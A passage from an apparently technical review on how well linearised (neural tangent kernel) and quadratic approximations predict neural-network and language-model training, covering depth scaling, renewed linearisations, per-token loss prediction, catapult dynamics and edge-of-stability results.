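In a transformer with $L$ residual blocks, the hidden state after block $\ell$ is

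$$h^{\ell+1}=h^\ell+L^{-\alpha}F_\ell(h^\ell)$$

where $\alpha$, between 0.5 and 1, sets how much smaller each block's contribution becomes in a deeper model. Dey and colleagues call a layer lazy with respect to some earlier weights if it depends on them nonlinearly but an update to them changes the layer almost exactly as its linearisation predicts:

$$\frac{|\Delta h-\Delta h^{\text{lin}}|}{|\Delta h^{\text{lin}}|}\to0$$

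as the width and depth grow.

Their toy example has width 1 and blocks of the form $F(h)=W_2W_1h$. For the whole stack to change by a moderate amount in one update, each weight has to move by about $L^{\alpha-1}$. The first-order effect of one block is then about $L^{-\alpha}\cdot L^{\alpha-1}=1/L$. The second-order effect contains the product $\Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1$ and is about $L^{-\alpha}\cdot L^{2(\alpha-1)}=L^{\alpha-2}$, so the ratio of second to first is $L^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha=0.5$ this ratio falls as $1/\sqrt L$, so going from 2 blocks to 200 cuts it by a factor of ten. Dey and colleagues call the $\alpha=1$ version CompleteP because the ratio then doesn't shrink with depth, and every layer keeps learning nonlinearly.

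The kernel can still change when the blocks are lazy. With $\alpha=0.5$, only the nonlinear effect of each block's own weights fades. The hidden states still change by an amount that doesn't vanish, which is feature learning in Yang and Hu's sense.

Dey and colleagues compared the set-ups on language models with 1.5 billion weights outside the embeddings, each trained on 20 tokens per weight. The savings in the table are reductions in training compute relative to μP for a model of the same shape.

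| Set-up | Loss, 32 layers | Compute saved | Loss, 179 layers | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP | 2.302 | 0% | 2.386 | 0% |
| $\alpha=0.5$ (lazy) | 2.326 | −19.6% | 2.417 | −23.7% |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 11.8% | 2.330 | 34.4% |

The lazy version did worst and CompleteP did best, as this view would predict. But the savings don't measure the value of avoiding laziness, because μP isn't the lazy version and Dey and colleagues attribute CompleteP's advantage over it to better-tuned settings. The best learning rate for a 2-layer model stayed the best up to 128 layers only with CompleteP. The lazy version had the same tuning problem as μP. Dey and colleagues give a heuristic argument that laziness may cause the lazy version's problem, because the best settings for a shallow model depend partly on nonlinear effects that fade as the model gets deeper.

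### The gap between fixed kernels and trained networks

The most direct comparisons between fixed kernels and real networks come from image classifiers and are several years old. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses and compared it with two fixed kernels, the network's own eNTK before training and the infinite-width kernel. They used the kernel parameterisation throughout, so all three would have been equivalent if the network were wide enough.

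In each case the error fell roughly as a power of the number of images. The last column follows from the exponent.

| Model | Exponent | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| eNTK at the start | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |

A fixed kernel's disadvantage therefore grows with the amount of data. Networks a quarter as wide and sixteen times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, well above either kernel's. With a fixed set of 4,000 images, widening the network first raised its accuracy, then lowered it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the exponent only to 0.262, so large training steps don't explain most of the network's advantage.

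The starting kernel contains some information about what a network will learn. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) shows that one can rank tasks by their difficulty for a deep network using their alignment with that kernel. But according to Vyas and colleagues, the same paper also found that networks gain more from extra data than their starting kernels do. Even *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), which is mostly about the linear theory, describes linearised networks as "significantly less powerful than fully trained neural networks".

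To find out when the kernel changes, Fort and colleagues measured its rotation over intervals of 0.4 epochs. In a 20-layer residual network, the speed of rotation fell sharply over the first two or three epochs and then settled at a constant value above zero. This happened even with a constant learning rate, so drops in the learning rate can't account for the slowdown.

They also switched from normal training to training the linearised model at different points in a 200-epoch run. Switching after three or four epochs was enough for the threefold improvement over the initial kernel, but they had to wait 30 to 90 epochs to match a full run of normal training.

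Large learning rates could explain that delay, so Fort and colleagues also compared the linearised model with normal training at a very low learning rate. Normal training still did better when the switch came in the first few epochs, but the two were about equal when it came later. The early changes in the kernel therefore improve the network even at a very low learning rate, while the advantage of normal training later in the run seems to depend on large steps.

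Vyas and colleagues dispute that there are two phases. They took the kernel at many points in training, fitted each one to the whole training set and recorded its test error. The error barely changed for the first half epoch, then followed a straight line on logarithmic axes for the rest of the 32 epochs they plotted, so it fell by the same proportion between epochs 1 and 2 as between epochs 16 and 32. On ordinary axes this looks like fast learning followed by slow learning, so they regard their results as compatible with Fort and colleagues' data. Fort and colleagues also measured something different, how fast the kernel rotates, and a kernel can rotate slowly while still becoming steadily more useful. In both sets of experiments the kernel kept changing long after the first few epochs.

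### Evidence from transformers

No published work seems to have measured how a language model's kernel changes during pretraining. The calculation is feasible, at least for small models. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) computes a version of the kernel for the hidden states of Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million weights, without writing out the full table, but only for models that have finished pretraining.

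The closest measurement of a large transformer is in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026), which tracks the kernel of a vision transformer on ten inputs over 800 epochs. The kernel's distance from a reference kernel drops sharply in the first 50 epochs, and the table of kernel values looks the same from epoch 219 onwards. Ten inputs are very few, and such a table might not show a change in a weak direction. The timing is also hard to apply to language models, which typically see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times.

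Small transformers that learn modular addition (adding hours on a clock face) provide more detailed evidence. These models often memorise their training examples first and learn the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews several studies of the kernel in this setting, including two from Lin (2025) and Mohamadi and colleagues (2024). Lin found that the kernel's strongest directions line up with waves around the clock face, which are useful features for the task, and that this alignment changes during grokking. Mohamadi and colleagues showed that a network in the early fixed-kernel phase can need more examples than one that learns features. Modular addition has a single exact rule, unlike most of what a language model learns.

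### The kernel at the end of training

Defenders of the kernel approach can reply that one should take the kernel late in training, when it already contains the learned features. In support of this, Vyas and colleagues took the kernel of a fully trained network, fitted it to the same images from scratch, and got accuracy very close to the network's. The fit did not include the network's own outputs, so the match was not automatic. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (2025) argues that the kernel after training can replace the original network entirely.

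The relevant kernel for fine-tuning is the one at the pretrained weights. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that this kernel stays stable during fine-tuning if the transformer is wide enough. The proof doesn't need random starting weights, which removes one of the main objections to applying the older theory to fine-tuning.

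This is a good defence of using the kernel for fine-tuning, but the view still holds for pretraining, because the only way to obtain the learned kernel is to train the network and let the kernel change. A learned kernel can also become outdated. Vyas and colleagues froze kernels after training on 16,000 and 64,000 images and then fitted them to training sets of different sizes. The frozen kernels' exponents were about 0.10, lower than the untrained kernel's 0.185. The kernel from 64,000 images was more accurate than the one from 16,000, and kernels kept improving with up to a million images. A kernel from one stage of training is therefore useful, but it misses the features that the network would learn from more data. The kernel has the same limitation in fine-tuning when a task needs features that the pretrained model lacks, as Malladi and colleagues' results on classifying questions suggest.

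This view denies that the fixed-kernel approximation holds for training from scratch, and that the model linearised at random weights ends up making the same predictions as the real network. It is compatible with the third claim about training, that one-step predictions are accurate, as the one-weight network showed. In the infinitely wide linear network above, about 440 steps with $s=0.001$ raise the output from 0 to 1. The kernel grows by 41%, but the remainders of all the steps add up to only 0.0002. Applying the starting kernel to the same steps would have given a predicted final output of 0.88.

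## The view that linearity holds locally and must be renewed

In that network, the starting kernel predicts a final output of 0.88 when the real output is 1. Recomputing the kernel once, halfway through the run, raises the prediction to 0.92, and using ten kernels computed at evenly spaced points raises it to 0.98. The fourth view relies on recomputing the kernel in this way, and the view's usefulness depends on how long each linearisation stays accurate.

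### What renewal does to the error

By the square law, linearising ten times during training instead of once cuts the total error to about a tenth. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, linearised at every step. They trained a small network on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, added up the first-order predictions for all the steps, and compared the total with the network's real outputs. At small learning rates the error was negligible, and orders of magnitude smaller than that of a single expansion around the starting weights. The method needs the gradient of every training and test example at every step, so it is meant for analysing training, not replacing it.

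Adding up predictions in this way requires the real weights at each step, so it can't forecast a run. To make a forecast, one trains the linearised model for a stretch, copies the resulting weights into the real network and linearises again at those weights. Any error in one stretch carries over into the next.

The one-weight network shows how this can work. Its output is $w^2$ on text $u$ and $w$ on text $o$. Ordinary training moves $w$ from 1 to 3, which raises the output on $u$ from 1 to 9. In the table, each linearised model trains until its own output on $u$ reaches 9.

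| Linearisation | Weight afterwards (also the output on $o$) | Real output on $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 11.56 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 9.14 |
| 4 | 3.0001 | 9.001 |

The first linearisation overshoots badly, but the later ones correct it because each starts from the real output at the current weight. An inaccurate linearisation can therefore be useful if it is renewed. The procedure also gets the output on $o$ right, but only because just one positive weight fits the target. A language model has many sets of weights that fit its training text about equally well, and renewal may reach a different set than ordinary training does.

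Goldwaser and Ge (2022), in *Understanding Sparse Feature Updates in Deep Networks using Iterative Linearisation*, tried this procedure on image classifiers, with $K$ training steps between renewals. Setting $K=1$ gives ordinary gradient descent, and never renewing gives a fixed kernel. On CIFAR-10, a network with $K$ at five million reached 81.4% accuracy, against 82.3% for ordinary training. 8 to 12 renewals were enough to come close to ordinary training, which recomputes the Jacobian hundreds of thousands of times. Without any renewal, adding data improved accuracy more slowly.

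A few renewals can produce a good network that still differs from the one ordinary training would have found. At the end of training, the rarely renewed network's first-layer filters often resembled those of the ordinary network about a tenth of the way through. Simple classifiers trained on its hidden activations were also less accurate than those trained on the ordinary network's.

It also matters when one first linearises the network. In an experiment with 512 images of digits, *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) reports that a network linearised after only ten steps closely tracked the real one. Fort and colleagues found that the kernel's early slowdown coincides with the disappearance of an "error barrier", a rise in error along the straight line between two copies of a network that started from the same checkpoint but were trained on the data in different orders.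 *Taylorized Training* (2020) instead keeps expanding around the starting weights but includes higher-order terms.

### How long one linearisation lasts in pretraining

Meterez and colleagues tested the local view on a language model, as part of a larger research effort at Harvard's Kempner Institute. The abstract of Sham Kakade's ICML talk, *How Far Can Quadratics Take Us?*, claims that a quadratic model can accurately predict much of how large-scale pretraining behaves. Lang (2026), in *Kempner Institute Co-Director’s ICML Plenary Showcases Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort*, quotes him as saying that the model forecasts "which run will win, and by how much". These claims are about the loss of whole runs, not the outputs on particular texts.

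Meterez and colleagues trained their 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens of web text, using batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. They tuned the learning rate for each batch size. The learning rate rose for the first 10% of training, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

They saved a checkpoint after every 10% of the training run. From each one, they trained for another 10% of the run on an expansion around that checkpoint, using the original run's optimizer state and learning-rate schedule. They did this with both the linearised model, which keeps the exact loss, and the quadratic model built from the Gauss-Newton matrix.

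The table shows how long each expansion stayed accurate, as a percentage of the total token budget. An expansion counts as accurate while its fall in loss since the checkpoint is within 10% of the original run's fall. For example, if the original run's loss fell from 3.00 to 2.90, the expansion's loss would have to be between 2.89 and 2.91.

| Batch size | Expansion | From 10% | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
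|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearised | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linearised | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearised | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

The figures rise in steps of about 0.3, so 0.0 probably means the expansion had already failed at the first measurement. The highest possible figure is 10.0 because the test stopped there.

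At the halfway point, the linearised model would need renewing about four to ten times to cover the next tenth of training. Near the end, one linearisation covers the whole tenth. But Meterez and colleagues started every expansion from a checkpoint of the original run, rather than from the end of the previous linearised stretch, so no errors carried over.

The linearised model computes the softmax exactly, so its early failures must come from the network's curvature. The quadratic model uses the same linearised network but also approximates the loss with a quadratic, which adds error. Starting from the 70% checkpoint with batches of one sequence, this second approximation shortened the accurate stretch from 4.5% to 1.0%.

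The number of steps since the last renewal poorly predicts when the next one will be needed. From the 50% checkpoint, the linearised model stayed accurate for about 29,000 steps with batches of one sequence, but only about 66 steps with batches of 1,024. Measured in tokens, the two periods differ by just over a factor of two.

### Averaged weights and a falling learning rate

Meterez and colleagues scored the trained weights in the real network, so their test would detect the error in the one-weight network, where the first linearised model fits its target perfectly but the real output at the same weight is 25. However, the test compares only average losses, and two sets of weights can have the same loss but make different predictions. It therefore shows that any changes in the kernel during a stretch made little difference to the loss, but not that the kernel stayed fixed.

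The scored weights were also a moving average over the most recent 4% of training. Averaging cancels much of the random movement from step to step, so the test mainly concerns the slower drift of the weights. The average could also create some agreement by itself, since at first it consists of weights from the original run. But by the end of the stretch from the 90% checkpoint, only about 7% of the average would come from before the checkpoint, so the late agreement is not just a leftover from the original run. The figures for shorter stretches are harder to interpret, because after a stretch of 1.0% from the 50% checkpoint, about 61% of the average would still come from before the checkpoint.

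The falling learning rate is a more serious complication. The rate was at its peak at the 10% checkpoint, about 63% of the peak at the 50% checkpoint and about 13% at the 90% checkpoint. Over the last tenth of training, it averaged about a ninth of its average over the first tenth after the warm-up. If the updates were otherwise similar, the weights would have moved about a ninth as far, and the first-order prediction's relative error would also have been about a ninth as large.

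Another possible explanation is that the early loss landscape changes too quickly for any one expansion to stay accurate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained language models with 93 million and 170 million weights. The largest eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian jumped after the first update and then fell sharply early in training, and the loss curve along a random direction became wider. A linearised model can account for high curvature through the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, but it can't reproduce curvature changes that come from the network's nonlinearity, because its Jacobian is fixed.

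This can explain the failures at the earliest checkpoints better than it can explain the improvement in the second half of training. Meterez and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix changed little between the 50% and 100% checkpoints, while the stretch over which the linearised model stayed accurate grew from between 1.0% and 2.3% to the full 10%. The corresponding eigenvectors may still have rotated, but the falling learning rate seems a more likely cause of the improvement.

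Meterez and colleagues' runs with a constant learning rate after the warm-up support this. These runs used the same weight averaging, but the expansions were much less stable and tracked the original runs "very poorly". The researchers suspect that a constant rate keeps training close to the point where it becomes unstable, but they leave this for later work.

The constant learning rate makes the late steps larger, but it may also have led to weights where the network is less linear. To separate these effects, one could take a late checkpoint from a constant-rate run and lower the rate for both the real network and the linearised one. If the two networks then agreed, the step size would be the cause. Until someone tries this, the 10% figure applies only to the last part of a run with a decaying learning rate, in a model of one size trained with one optimizer.

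### Training through a chain of linearised problems

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, did link the stretches together. They trained language models with 45 million and 150 million weights by solving one linearised problem after another. Their Gauss-Newton method repeats three operations, which together make one outer step:

- It linearises the network at the current weights and expands the loss to second order, as in Meterez and colleagues' quadratic model.
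- It lowers this approximate loss with many inner steps of Muon, an optimizer for language models, using new text for each inner step.
- It moves the real weights all or part of the way to the result, and picks the fraction that gives the lowest loss on the real network. The options are 100%, 71%, 50%, 35% and 25%.

The last operation is a line search. It lets the method use a linearised solution that would have gone too far.

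All runs began after a short warm-up with AdamW. In the most extreme run on a budget of 3 billion tokens, each outer step used 120 million tokens, or 4% of the budget, and took about 900 inner steps with a single linearisation. After 20 outer steps, the model, which had 150 million weights, reached a loss of 3.45. AdamW reached 3.4 in about 2,500 steps with batches of 1.2 million tokens, but its loss stayed above 4.4 with batches of 120 million tokens.

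With no limit on data, the Gauss-Newton method reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 outer steps, compared with 292 steps for SOAP, the best existing optimizer tested. These are counts of updates to the real network's weights, not of total work. Each of the 54 steps used 240 million tokens, for a total of about 13 billion, over four times the budget in the previous test.

Abreu and colleagues also tested a variant that keeps the exact cross-entropy loss on the linearised network. It reached almost the same losses as the quadratic version, without the line search that the quadratic version needed to train stably.

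A two-token example suggests why. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 1% in a context where it comes next half the time. The exact loss on the linearised network has its minimum where the token's logit has risen by 4.6 relative to the other's, which is the correct change. At a probability of 1%, the loss has a slope of −0.49 and a curvature of 0.0099, so the quadratic approximation has its minimum at a rise of 0.49/0.0099, or about 49. Such overshoots may also explain why Meterez and colleagues' quadratic model failed sooner than their linearised one, since they didn't use a line search.

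In another variant, Abreu and colleagues linearised each layer separately, with the other layers held fixed, and then combined the updates. This took 78 outer steps instead of 54 to reach a loss of 3.25. They also had to let the line search shorten the combined update to as little as 4% of its length, probably because each layer's update was correcting the same error.

These results show that a single linearisation can provide a useful update over 4% of the training budget, even early in training. In Meterez and colleagues' runs, the linearised model tracked the real one from the 10% checkpoint for at most 0.3% of the budget. The two findings are compatible because tracking ordinary training is harder than lowering the loss. The one-weight network also reached the right answer by a route ordinary training would never have taken.

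Abreu and colleagues may also have taken steps shorter than a complete Gauss-Newton step. Their results depended on the choice of inner optimizer and on whether each inner problem started from the previous solution, so they infer that they weren't solving the linearised problems exactly. Goldwaser and Ge point out that stopping early has much the same effect as penalising distance from the point of linearisation, because the weights have less time to move away.

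### Single tokens and the average loss

Meterez and colleagues measured the average loss, as did Abreu and colleagues. But predicting how training on one text affects another requires accuracy on individual tokens. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this accuracy for single steps. The models had 14 million to 472 million weights and were trained for 262,144 steps, using AdamW and a learning rate that stayed constant after the warm-up.

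The researchers took the weights at a checkpoint and the optimizer's next update, and measured each token's loss at many points along the line of that update. The slope of this curve at the checkpoint, multiplied by the length of the update, gives the first-order prediction of the change in the token's loss. They used this method because computing a separate gradient for every token would have taken too much computation. They then compared the prediction with the actual change. The tokens came from held-out text, so the test measured how an update affected text outside the training batch.

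For most tokens, the curve looked straight over the length of the update. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was close to 1.0 after "loss deceleration", an abrupt slowdown in learning between steps 4,600 and 6,000, about 2% of the way through the run. It was weaker before then. The sharpness of the loss along the update peaked before the slowdown and then fell, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the landscape becomes flatter early in training.

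The learning rate was constant, so a falling rate can't explain the later accuracy. Meterez and colleagues' long-range expansions did poorly at a constant rate. Together, these results suggest that individual steps can remain nearly linear while their errors add up over a long stretch of training, although the two groups trained different models.

A correlation of 1.0 doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. It would be the same if every prediction were twice the actual change, or if every prediction were off by the same amount. An error shared by all tokens can matter a great deal for the average loss, because many of the individual changes cancel. Mircea and colleagues measure this cancellation with

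$$D=1-\frac{\left|\sum_i\Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i|\Delta\ell_i|}$$

where $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the loss on token $i$. $D$ is 0 if all the losses move in the same direction and 1 if the changes cancel completely.

They compared each token's loss at each checkpoint with its loss after twice as many steps. During the slowdown, $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, and the average size of a token's change fell from 0.75 to 0.5. The change in average loss is this size times $1-D$, so it fell from 0.375 to 0.025, mostly because more of the tokens' changes cancelled each other.

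Suppose the predicted change in loss is too low by 0.02 on every token. This error is only 4% of a typical token's change after the slowdown, and it doesn't affect the correlation between predicted and actual changes. But the predicted improvement in average loss is then 0.045, when the actual improvement is 0.025. The softmax causes errors of this kind because its correction always raises the loss, though by different amounts on different tokens. The changes that a single update makes on held-out text cancel almost completely well before the slowdown, so predictions of their average are even more sensitive to a shared error.

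The average can also be accurate when the predictions for individual tokens are useless. Suppose the errors on individual tokens are typically 0.5, as large as the changes themselves, but are independent and have random signs. Their average over 10,000 tokens is typically about 0.005, a fifth of the real improvement of 0.025, and over a million tokens about 0.0005. Meterez and colleagues' loss curves would then look good even if the linearised model were wrong about which tokens had improved.

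Mircea and colleagues test one step at a time, and they note that improvements in loss seem to depend on how many steps interact. Meterez and colleagues test long stretches of training but measure only averages. Their released code and experimental data should make it easier to combine the two tests by comparing the real and linearised models token by token at the end of each stretch.

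## Does the prediction survive large learning rates?

The learning rate strongly affects how accurate each one-step prediction is and how quickly the errors add up. Developers tend to choose rates close to the highest at which training remains stable, and near that limit the second-order terms that the kernel leaves out help determine the course of training.

### When the loss rises instead of falling

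With $g$ for the gradient of the loss and $H$ for its Hessian, a step of plain gradient descent changes the loss to second order by

$$\Delta L\approx-\eta\|g\|^2+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg=-\eta\|g\|^2\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_g}{2}\Big),\qquad \lambda_g=\frac{g^{\top}Hg}{\|g\|^2}$$

The predicted first-order change in loss, $-\eta\|g\|^2$, is always negative. Curvature along the gradient, $\lambda_g$, cancels half of this decrease when $\lambda_g = 1/\eta$ and all of it when $\lambda_g = 2/\eta$. When $\lambda_g$ is above $2/\eta$, the loss rises, so the first-order prediction has the wrong sign.

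Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, call this curvature the directional sharpness. It is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector, so it can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, which is called the sharpness. They also measure the limit directly by trying steps of different lengths along an update until they find where the loss starts to rise, which usually takes five or six evaluations.

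The kernel can predict a model's outputs accurately even when the first-order prediction of the loss is wrong. Suppose the model's output is a single weight $w$, which starts at 0, and the loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, with a target of 1. At a learning rate of 2.5, a gradient step moves $w$ to 2.5. The kernel predicts this output exactly because the output is linear in $w$. But the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.125, while the first-order approximation predicts that it will fall by 2.5. All the curvature here comes from the loss function, so, as with the softmax error, the remedy is to predict the outputs first and then compute the loss from them exactly. In a language model, the error in each logit then depends on that logit's own curvature, which may be small even where the loss is sharp.

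The loss on a different text $o$ can change sign much sooner. If its gradient is $g_o$ and its Hessian $H_o$, the same step changes its loss by

$$\Delta L_o\approx-\eta\,g_o\cdot g+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}H_o\,g$$

When the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, the first term is small, so modest curvature can turn a predicted improvement into a deterioration.

### The catapult model

Over many steps, large learning rates can also change the kernel itself. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues worked out an example in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*. Their network has two layers of $n$ weights each, $u$ and $v$, and a single training example with input 1 and target 0. Its output is $f=u\cdot v/\sqrt n$ and its loss is $f^2/2$. One gradient step gives

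$$u'=u-\frac{\eta f}{\sqrt n}\,v,\qquad v'=v-\frac{\eta f}{\sqrt n}\,u$$

The kernel of the example with itself is $\lambda=(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)/n$. Multiplying $u'$ by $v'$ gives the new output, and adding their squared lengths gives the new kernel:

$$f'=f\Big(1-\eta\lambda+\frac{\eta^2f^2}{n}\Big),\qquad \lambda'=\lambda+\frac{\eta f^2}{n}(\eta\lambda-4)$$

Both equations are exact. In an infinitely wide network, the terms containing $n$ vanish, the kernel stays constant, and each step multiplies the output by $1-\eta\lambda$. Training then converges if $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$ and diverges if it is above. In a finite-width network, a rate between $2/\lambda$ and $4/\lambda$ also makes the output grow at first. But $\eta\lambda-4$ is negative at those rates, so the kernel shrinks, and it shrinks faster as the output grows.

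The table shows the training of a network of width 100 with $\eta=1.5$, whose output starts at 1 and whose kernel starts at 2. Training is stable only once the kernel has fallen below $2/\eta$, or 1.33.

| Step | Output | Kernel | Output if the kernel stayed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.98 | 1.99 | −2 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 1.93 | 4 |
| 3 | −5.88 | 1.69 | −8 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 0.93 | 16 |
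| 5 | 0.22 | 0.16 | −32 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 64 |

The fixed kernel looks adequate for two steps, but its prediction is far off by the fifth. By then the real network has almost reached its target, and its kernel has shrunk to less than a tenth of its original size. No fixed kernel can reproduce both the early growth and the later convergence, because a kernel large enough to produce the growth makes it continue indefinitely.

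Recomputing the kernel before every step helps, but it can still leave a large error. On the fourth step, the current kernel predicts that the output will rise by 14.9, but it actually rises by 10.3. The difference is $\eta^2f^3/n$, which is negligible on the first step and large once the output has grown.

When the learning rate is above the stability limit, extra width only delays the change in the kernel. At width $n$, the output has to reach roughly $\sqrt n$ before the kernel changes much, and it doubles on each step, so this takes about ten steps at a width of one million. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' theorem about wide networks, which assumes a learning rate below the limit.

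Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three ranges of learning rate in deep networks with ordinary nonlinearities, where training with ReLU units could avoid diverging at rates of up to about $12/\lambda$. Test accuracy was often best in the catapult range. They used squared loss throughout. With cross-entropy, by contrast, no entry of the residual can exceed 1 in size, so under plain gradient descent a linearised model with an exact softmax can overshoot and oscillate, but its logits can't keep doubling at every step.

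### The edge of stability

A catapult happens when the sharpness starts above the stability limit, but in training that starts below the limit, the sharpness often climbs towards it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on the whole dataset at each step and found that the sharpness rose to the limit, $2/\eta$, and then hovered there for much of the run. The loss went up on some steps but kept falling over longer periods. When they lowered the learning rate partway through, the sharpness immediately began to rise again until it reached the new, higher limit.

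The limit follows from a quadratic approximation. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. If the sharpness is 210, the factor is −1.1, so the weights oscillate around the minimum and the amplitude doubles about every seven steps. A quadratic model would then diverge because its curvature can't change.

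Meterez and colleagues credit the explanation of why real networks don't diverge to Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), whose *Self-Stabilization* traces it to the third-order term of the loss. A loss with two weights is enough to show how this works:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,y\,x^2-c\,y$$

Here $x$ is the position along the sharp direction, $y$ is the curvature in that direction, and $c$ is a positive constant that makes the loss fall as the curvature rises. Gradient descent gives

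$$x'=(1-\eta y)\,x,\qquad y'=y+\eta\Big(c-\frac{x^2}{2}\Big)$$

While $x$ is small, $y$ grows. Once $y$ passes $2/\eta$, the swings in $x$ grow too, and when $x^2$ exceeds $2c$ they push $y$ back down. The swings then shrink and $y$ grows again. The push comes from the term $\tfrac12yx^2$, which is cubic in the two weights together. The push has the same sign whether $x$ is positive or negative, so it accumulates even though the swings cancel out.

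This matters for the kernel because, with squared loss and small residuals, the sharpness is close to the kernel's largest eigenvalue. Training first increases that eigenvalue and then holds it at a level set by the learning rate. Two runs that start from the same weights but use different learning rates will therefore develop different kernels, which the fixed-kernel approximation rules out.

Most language models train with Adam and small batches, and both change the limit. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues extended the result to Adam in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), using the Hessian after Adam's rescaling of the weights. Kalra and colleagues give the limit for Adam without weight decay as

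$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where $\beta_1$ controls how long Adam remembers past gradients. At the common value of 0.9, the limit is 19 times higher than it would be without this memory. A single update can still raise the loss well before that, so a rise in loss doesn't mean that training is unstable. They trained small GPT-style models and found that the rescaled sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the limit while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed.

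With small batches, the loss fluctuates whether or not the learning rate is near its limit. A blog post from MIT's Poggio Lab explains that the sharpness on the full dataset usually doesn't show where that limit is either. Suppose one example in a hundred has a curvature of 100 in some direction and the rest have none. The average curvature is 1, which allows a learning rate $\eta$ of up to 2 on the full dataset. But with batches of one, a step on the rare example multiplies the error in that direction by $1-100\eta$, and the average squared error grows if $\eta$ is above 0.02. The limit is 0.18 for batches of 10 and 1.0 for batches of 100. It is roughly proportional to batch size while batches are small, then levels off.

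### Stability tests on language models

Meterez and colleagues looked for both kinds of limit in their 150-million-weight model. They started from checkpoints at 10%, 50% and 100% of the run, replaced the loss with the quadratic built from the Gauss-Newton matrix, froze Adam's rescaling and trained for another tenth of the token budget. They multiplied the learning rate and the batch size each by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, and ran every combination with ten random orderings of the data. Runs with an original batch size of one had fewer combinations because the batch couldn't be made smaller. They counted a run as divergent if its loss reached 100.

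The quadratic sometimes diverged at the original learning rate, but halving the rate always made it stable, so the original rate was never more than about twice the limit. With batches of 1 and 64, doubling the learning rate had much the same effect as halving the batch size, as in the rare-example case, but with batches of 1,024, only the learning rate mattered.

The limit depends partly on their test setup. They removed the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature, because otherwise nearly every combination diverged after a single spike. They attribute the spikes to rare tokens and rarely active neurons. Adam's running average of squared gradients falls almost to zero for the weights involved, so freezing the average makes the next update to them enormous.

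*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. An earlier version of the paper included models of up to 1.7 billion weights and reached the same main conclusions. Cai, Huang and colleagues used the full Hessian, which always had some negative eigenvalues, so training on the quadratic would diverge at any learning rate. To remove this source of divergence, they added a penalty on distance from the checkpoint, just strong enough to cancel the most negative curvature they had measured. They then trained on the penalized quadratic at a range of learning rates.

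At many checkpoints, the highest stable learning rate was close to the one in use. In one example, the quadratic remained stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Training can also run at rates far above this limit. In runs with a peak rate of 0.04, the estimated limit averaged only a tenth of the actual rate, and the final loss was higher. After the learning rate dropped, training moved away from the limit. It sometimes returned to it after a moderate drop, but not after a large one.

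The two groups differ on small batches. Cai and colleagues found that training left the edge when the batch size was too small. One of their small models spent much of its training at the edge with batches of 512 and 1,024. Below a threshold batch size, the quadratic stayed stable after the early phase at every learning rate they tried. The threshold was higher for datasets where larger batches could be used without harming the final loss.

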